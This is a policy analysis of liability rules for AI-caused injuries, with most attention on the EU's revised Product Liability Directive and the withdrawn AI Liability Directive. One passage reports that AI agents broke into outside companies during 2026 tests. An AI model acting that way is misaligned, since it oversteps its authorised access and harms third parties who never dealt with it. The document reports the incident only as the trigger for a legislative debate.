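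A low cap also discourages lawyers from taking cases. With a one-third fee and an even chance of winning, a lawyer expects $8,333 from each $50,000 claim but only $2,500 from a claim capped at $15,000. If proving the fault costs $3 million, a lawyer with 2,000 capped claims would expect to have only $1,000 per claim left for everything else. Many lawyers would refuse, so the $15 million in the table is probably too high.

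A large AI developer pays most claims against it from its own funds, so a cap on damages should weaken its care more than malpractice caps weakened doctors'. The best argument for a cap is that some firms will leave the market without one, as suppliers of implant materials did. But those suppliers feared ruin from thousands of claims at once, and limiting the payment to each victim addresses that risk only indirectly.

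Europe has tried the more direct method of limiting a firm's total liability. Under the European Union's 1985 product liability law, a member state could limit what a producer owed for deaths and injuries from identical products with the same defect, as long as the limit was at least €70 million. Germany's limit is €85 million, according to the law firm Ashurst. If all 10,000 victims in the example won, the firm would owe at most $85 million under the German limit (treating euros as dollars), so it would still make the $20 million repair. But if the repair cost $100 million, the firm would save money by not making it, even though the repair would prevent $500 million of harm.

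The EU's new product liability law abolishes these limits. In *Next Generation EU Product Liability*, the law professor Gerhard Wagner (2024) is puzzled that manufacturers gave up a protection they had fought hard for. He suggests that the flood of claims they once feared never came, and that many of the goods Europeans buy now come from outside the EU, so European firms had less to lose. Claims were rare. A 2018 study cited by Wei, Verona and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability matters*, counted 547 product liability cases in 25 member states between 2000 and 2016, or about 34 a year. Manufacturers' willingness to lose the limits is therefore weak evidence of how AI developers would cope with unlimited liability if claims were common.

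### Panels and certificates of merit

Screening panels for malpractice claims had no detectable effect on how many claims patients made, though they may have discouraged some small ones. An AI panel could have one advantage over a malpractice panel, which has to study each patient's treatment separately. The AI panel could examine a shared fault once, by running the model thousands of times, and its opinion could be used in every victim's claim. A $200,000 panel would cost $100 for each of 2,000 claimants.

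Members for an AI panel might be hard to find. Indiana's panels draw on the state's doctors, but few people both understand the largest AI models well and have no ties to the companies that build them.

Delay is the more serious objection, because a faulty AI product may go on injuring people while the panel deliberates, whereas a malpractice patient's injury has already happened. If the 10,000 injuries in the example occur evenly over a year, a 180-day panel like Indiana's would finish after about 5,000 of them. A legislature could avoid this by letting a judge order an urgent repair before the panel reports. Delay has much less effect on the firm's incentive to remove the fault before release. At 5% interest, a $50 million bill due two years later still costs the firm about $45 million today, though a start-up may fail before the bill is due.

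Certificates of merit probably reduced malpractice lawsuits, perhaps including valid ones. For AI injuries, their effect would depend mostly on whether the rule required an expert statement for each claimant or one for the whole group. A separate $10,000 statement for each claimant would cost more than the $8,333 a lawyer could expect to earn per claim, so no lawyer would take the claims. A single statement shared by 2,000 claimants would cost each of them $5.

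An expert also needs evidence to examine, and the developer holds most of it. If the law requires the certificate before claimants can see that evidence, an honest expert may have to refuse to sign even when the claim is good. Giving claimants access to the evidence first would largely answer this objection.

### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

Panels and certificates make the claimant do more before a court will hear the case, whereas the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces the 1985 law, makes the manufacturer do more. Member states must write the directive's rules into their own law by 9 December 2026, and the rules apply to products put on the market from that date. Older products stay under the 1985 law, but a product that changes substantially through a software update, or through an AI system's own learning, counts as a new one.

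Some member states will not be ready to apply the EU Product Liability Directive. Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished transposing it and twelve other states had drafts, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive where things stand with member state transposition*. The German parliament passed its version in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026).

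Manufacturers are liable without proof of carelessness if their product is defective, meaning that it does not offer the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The directive covers all software sold or supplied commercially, including free apps. The preamble to the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes clear that this includes AI systems that run in the cloud. It also rules out several defences:

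- A warning does not make a defective product safe. This is almost the opposite of the RISE Act, which would reward disclosure with immunity.
- A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour is liable for the harm the behaviour causes.
- As long as the manufacturer can still send updates, it is liable for faults that appear after the sale and for failing to supply updates needed for safety.
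- Neither a contract nor national law can limit what the manufacturer owes the victim.

A manufacturer can still avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while it controlled the product. AI developers will probably use this defence often, since they do not fully understand their own models. Member states may abolish it for particular kinds of product.

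Claimants still have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive gives them two kinds of help, the first of which is access to evidence. A claimant who presents enough facts to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose the relevant evidence it holds. The court can also require the manufacturer to present complicated material in a form that is easy to understand. It must keep disclosure proportionate and can protect trade secrets, for example by limiting who may attend a hearing.

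The second kind of help is a set of presumptions that the manufacturer can disprove. A court must presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, if the claimant shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if the product obviously malfunctioned in normal use. Once a claimant has established a defect, the court must presume that it caused the damage if defects of that type typically do. If a case is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. Claimants suing over an AI system can qualify for this without explaining how the system works.

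If an AI system missed a patient's tumour in Indiana, the patient would normally need a panel's opinion before suing the doctor. Under the directive, a patient suing the developer could start with the scan, the system's report and a later diagnosis. If those made the claim plausible, the developer would have to produce its test results. The developer might still argue that software that performs poorly isn't unsafe, an objection Wei and colleagues also raise. But the directive requires courts to consider whether a product meant to prevent damage has failed to do so, and the patient could argue that a cancer detector is such a product.

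These rules make claims easier to win, but deterrence also depends on how many victims claim. In the example, raising the success rate from 50% to 80% would increase the firm's expected bill under ordinary lawsuits from $5 million to $8 million, still far below the $20 million cost of removing the fault. Even if every claim succeeded, 4% of victims would have to claim for the bill to match that cost. The law firm Covington (2025) expects the directive to bring more claims, but very few were brought under the old law. Organisations will be able to claim on behalf of many injured people at once, which could matter more than the presumptions.

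The directive also leaves out many AI injuries. Only individuals can claim, so Hugging Face could not have used it against OpenAI. The harm must be death, physical or medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that the person doesn't use solely for work, or damage to data that they don't use for work at all. Financial loss alone does not count, nor does discrimination. The directive doesn't treat information as a product, so a court may have to decide whether a chatbot's dangerous advice is a fault in software or merely bad information. A firm is not liable for a product that it never put on the market or into service, which probably excludes many experimental models.

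Small developers worry most about the expense of answering disclosure requests, and the directive gives them little direct help. It does exempt free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. A small firm whose software goes into a larger company's product can also agree with that company that it won't have to reimburse the company for damages. The victim can still sue either company, so the agreement does not reduce compensation.

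Another objection is that making manufacturers easier to sue could lead doctors to stop using their own judgment. In a simple model by Wei and colleagues, a doctor who wrongly overrules an AI system is fully liable, while one who wrongly follows it shares the liability with the manufacturer. If the doctor would owe $100,000 for wrongly overruling the system and $20,000 for wrongly following it, following it costs the doctor less on average whenever the system is right more than one time in six. But the model assumes that courts treat agreement with the software as a sign of reasonable care, and an American doctor who follows unusual advice from an AI system may be taking a risk instead.

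### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, for people suing over carelessness with an AI system. It would have made carelessness easier to prove without creating new grounds for suing. Under the articles reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)496*, someone who suspected that a high-risk AI system had harmed them could have asked a court for the evidence before suing, if the developer or user had refused to provide it. Courts could also have ordered firms to preserve evidence. If a claimant showed a breach of a relevant duty, the court would have presumed, under certain conditions, that the breach led to the system's harmful output.

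Access to evidence before suing was the most useful part of the proposal, because it would have helped people and their lawyers decide whether they had a case. It might also have discouraged weak claims, since lawyers could have dropped a case after seeing the evidence. The proposal also covered companies and the users of AI systems, such as hospitals, which the Product Liability Directive mostly leaves out.

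Members of the European Parliament disagreed about whether the proposed AI liability directive was needed. Agence Europe's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity* quotes a Liberal member who had heard from many interested parties that current law covered every known case. Axel Voss, the German conservative in charge of the proposal in Parliament, replied that businesses faced 27 different national liability laws. Wagner saw no urgent need for the proposal, which would have left most of those differences in place. The Commission formally withdrew it in October 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*.

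The debate reopened after AI agents broke into outside companies during tests in 2026. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members called in October for a new liability law. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants it to cover testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act, its main law on AI safety. The supporters have the better argument on compensation, because the AI Act can lead to fines for a developer, but a fine does not compensate the company that its agents attacked.

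### Incident reports and logs

A duty to report AI incidents to a regulator does little to help victims bring claims unless the regulator publishes the reports or the firm must also tell them. Since August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models and to fine them, according to Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, interviewed in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir 2026). The office could press a firm to remove a fault, but the 10,000 people in the example might still never learn what had injured them.

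The prediction that notice to victims would increase claims rests on indirect evidence. Lawsuits against some doctors rose after apology laws, but lawsuits generally fell at hospitals that disclosed mistakes and also offered money. Requiring notice without offers would probably produce results closer to those of the apology laws. Notice should be easier for AI injuries, since a developer usually knows who its users are and can write to all of them, though it cannot easily reach people who never used the product.

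Developers will object that reporting invites lawsuits and so discourages them from looking for faults. The objection is sound for faults that a firm discovers after release. Suppose the firm in the example discovers the fault only after all 10,000 people have been injured. It expects to pay $50 million if it reports the fault and $5 million if it stays silent. Even if courts let every claimant win against a silent firm, it would pay only $10 million. The law would have to add an expected fine of more than $40 million to make reporting cheaper, so if regulators catch half of the silent firms, the fine must exceed $80 million. A reporting duty with small penalties would mostly burden honest firms.

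The alternative is to make reporting less legally risky. Legislators could keep the report itself out of court, as apology laws do with a doctor's apology, while still letting claimants use the underlying facts. Victims would lose little evidence if the firm had to keep good logs.

Logs can show exactly what an AI system did, but a firm that has not kept them can't be made to produce them later. The EU treats logging as part of product safety, so if a law requires a product to record its operation and the product has no means of doing so, the court must presume that it was defective. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to have this capability (EU Law Analysis, 2023). But the EU has postponed the Act's duties for these systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). Until then, claimants will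 benefit from this presumption only if some other law requires the log.

Keeping logs costs money and may expose users' private conversations. If storage and security cost $300,000 a year, the expense would be minor for a large developer but would take a tenth of a start-up's $3 million budget. Exempting small firms would be risky because they are the most likely to go bankrupt before paying their victims. Requiring logs only for risky uses, such as medical advice, would be a better way to reduce the burden.

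### Notice with time to fix the fault

Some legislators may prefer to require victims to notify a developer and give it time to repair the product before suing. There is little evidence from malpractice on such waiting periods.

The idea suits AI better than medicine, because a developer can correct every copy of its product at once. But if a repair cancels the claims of people already injured, the firm has no reason to make it before release. Suppose the fault in the example injures people at an even rate over a year, the first complaint arrives after one month, and the firm then has two months to fix it. By then 2,500 people have been injured, and the firm pays only for the $20 million repair. It does better to wait, because it avoids even that bill if nobody complains.

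If the earlier victims keep their claims, 20% of them file and half of those succeed, the firm pays another $12.5 million. Waiting then costs the firm $32.5 million, which is more than removing the fault at the start. A period for repairs can therefore be harmless as long as it delays lawsuits without cancelling them. It should also be short, since another 833 people would be injured each extra month.

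The same developer may hesitate to repair the product if victims can use the improvement to prove that the old version was defective, as lawyers have warned makers of medical devices. The EU directive partly removes this fear by providing that a later update or better version does not by itself show that the earlier one was defective, though it can still be used as evidence.

### Safe harbours for audited firms

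Safe harbours for doctors affected hardly any malpractice claims. An AI safe harbour could affect far more, because one audit could protect a developer against every claim over its product rather than a single claim over one treatment.

Suppose the audit costs $2 million and has a 60% chance of finding the fault in the example. A firm that joins the scheme must pay $20 million to remove the fault if the audit finds it, and owes victims nothing if it doesn't. On average, joining costs the firm $14 million and leaves 4,000 people injured. A firm that expects to pay $5 million in ordinary lawsuits will not join. A firm that has to notify its users will join, because it would otherwise have paid $20 million to remove the fault, and more people will be injured as a result. A voluntary safe harbour mostly attracts firms that are worried about being held liable in court. This may be why doctors,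 who were already safe from liability if they followed good practice, ignored the one offered to them.

The example understates the value of audits because it assumes the firm already knows about the fault. An audit is worth much more when it finds dangers the firm has missed, since the threat of a lawsuit can't make a firm repair a fault it hasn't found. Compulsory audits would help in those cases even without any legal protection.

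Ball's proposed safe harbour is narrower because it covers only customers' misuse. The private certifiers would have to hold developers to a higher standard of care than ordinary law does. Ball proposes certifying companies instead of individual models, because developers now change their models almost every week and approval of one version would soon be out of date.

The main danger is that certifiers would compete for customers by being lenient. Ball's proposal includes safeguards, and the government could withdraw a lenient certifier's licence. But the government might not learn of the leniency until people had been injured, and victims of misuse could no longer expose it by suing the developer. The law could reduce the danger by treating certification as evidence of reasonable care that a claimant may challenge. EU law goes further in the victim's favour. Breaking a mandatory safety rule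 creates a presumption of defect, but obeying every rule is no defence unless a rule itself caused the defect.

### Early offers

Early offers like those the hospitals made could compensate people harmed by AI whose claims are too small for a lawyer to take, if the developer has a reason to make offers. A firm that expects to pay $5 million in court has no reason to write to 10,000 victims. It might have one if the law already required it to notify them.

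In the example, a victim who sues has an even chance of winning $50,000 and gives a third of any award to a lawyer, so the suit is worth about $17,000 on average. If the firm offered $17,000 to each of the 2,000 people who would otherwise claim, they would be no worse off and would have their money sooner. The firm would pay $34 million, which is less than the $50 million it would pay in court but more than the $20 million cost of removing the fault. If it could persuade them to accept less than $10,000 each, it would pay less than $20 million and would no longer have a financial incentive to remove the fault.

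This could easily happen, since an injured person who has just heard about the fault can't judge whether an offer is fair. The Massachusetts hospital programme encourages patients to bring a lawyer, but a chatbot user who receives an email with a button to accept $3,000 probably won't have one. An AI early-offer law would need an independent reviewer to set a minimum offer, and victims should have a few weeks to change their minds.

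### A fund with charges based on each firm's record

A fund for AI injuries that pays without proof of fault would reach more victims than lawsuits do, and New Zealand's scheme shows that it can do so cheaply. Whether the fund would prevent injuries depends on who pays for them. Suppose it receives 3,000 claims over the fault in the example and pays $30,000 on each, or $90 million in total. If 50 firms share the cost equally, the firm that caused the injuries pays $1.8 million and leaves the fault in place. Suppose instead that a quarter of the cost is charged according to each firm's record, which is about the largest share of a hospital's insurance premium that depends on its record, and the rest is shared equally. The firm then pays about $24 million, which is just enough to make prevention worthwhile.

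The evidence that such charges work comes from workers' compensation. Large AI developers, like large employers, should have enough claims for their records to be informative, at least about common injuries. A developer's record is less useful after it replaces its model, and useless for judging the risk of a catastrophe that has not happened yet.

Start-ups have no claims record. A flat entry fee would charge careful and careless start-ups the same amount, and a high fee would keep some out of the market. The fund could instead base a start-up's first charge on an audit, then adjust it as claims arrive. How well this works depends on how well auditors can judge risk in advance, and data-breach insurers made little effort to judge it.

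A fund is easier to defend if it only compensates victims whose developer has gone bankrupt. The EU directive allows member states to set one up, preferably without public money. Surviving firms would then pay for harms caused by bankrupt ones, which is unfair to careful firms but gives them a reason to support requiring newcomers to carry insurance.
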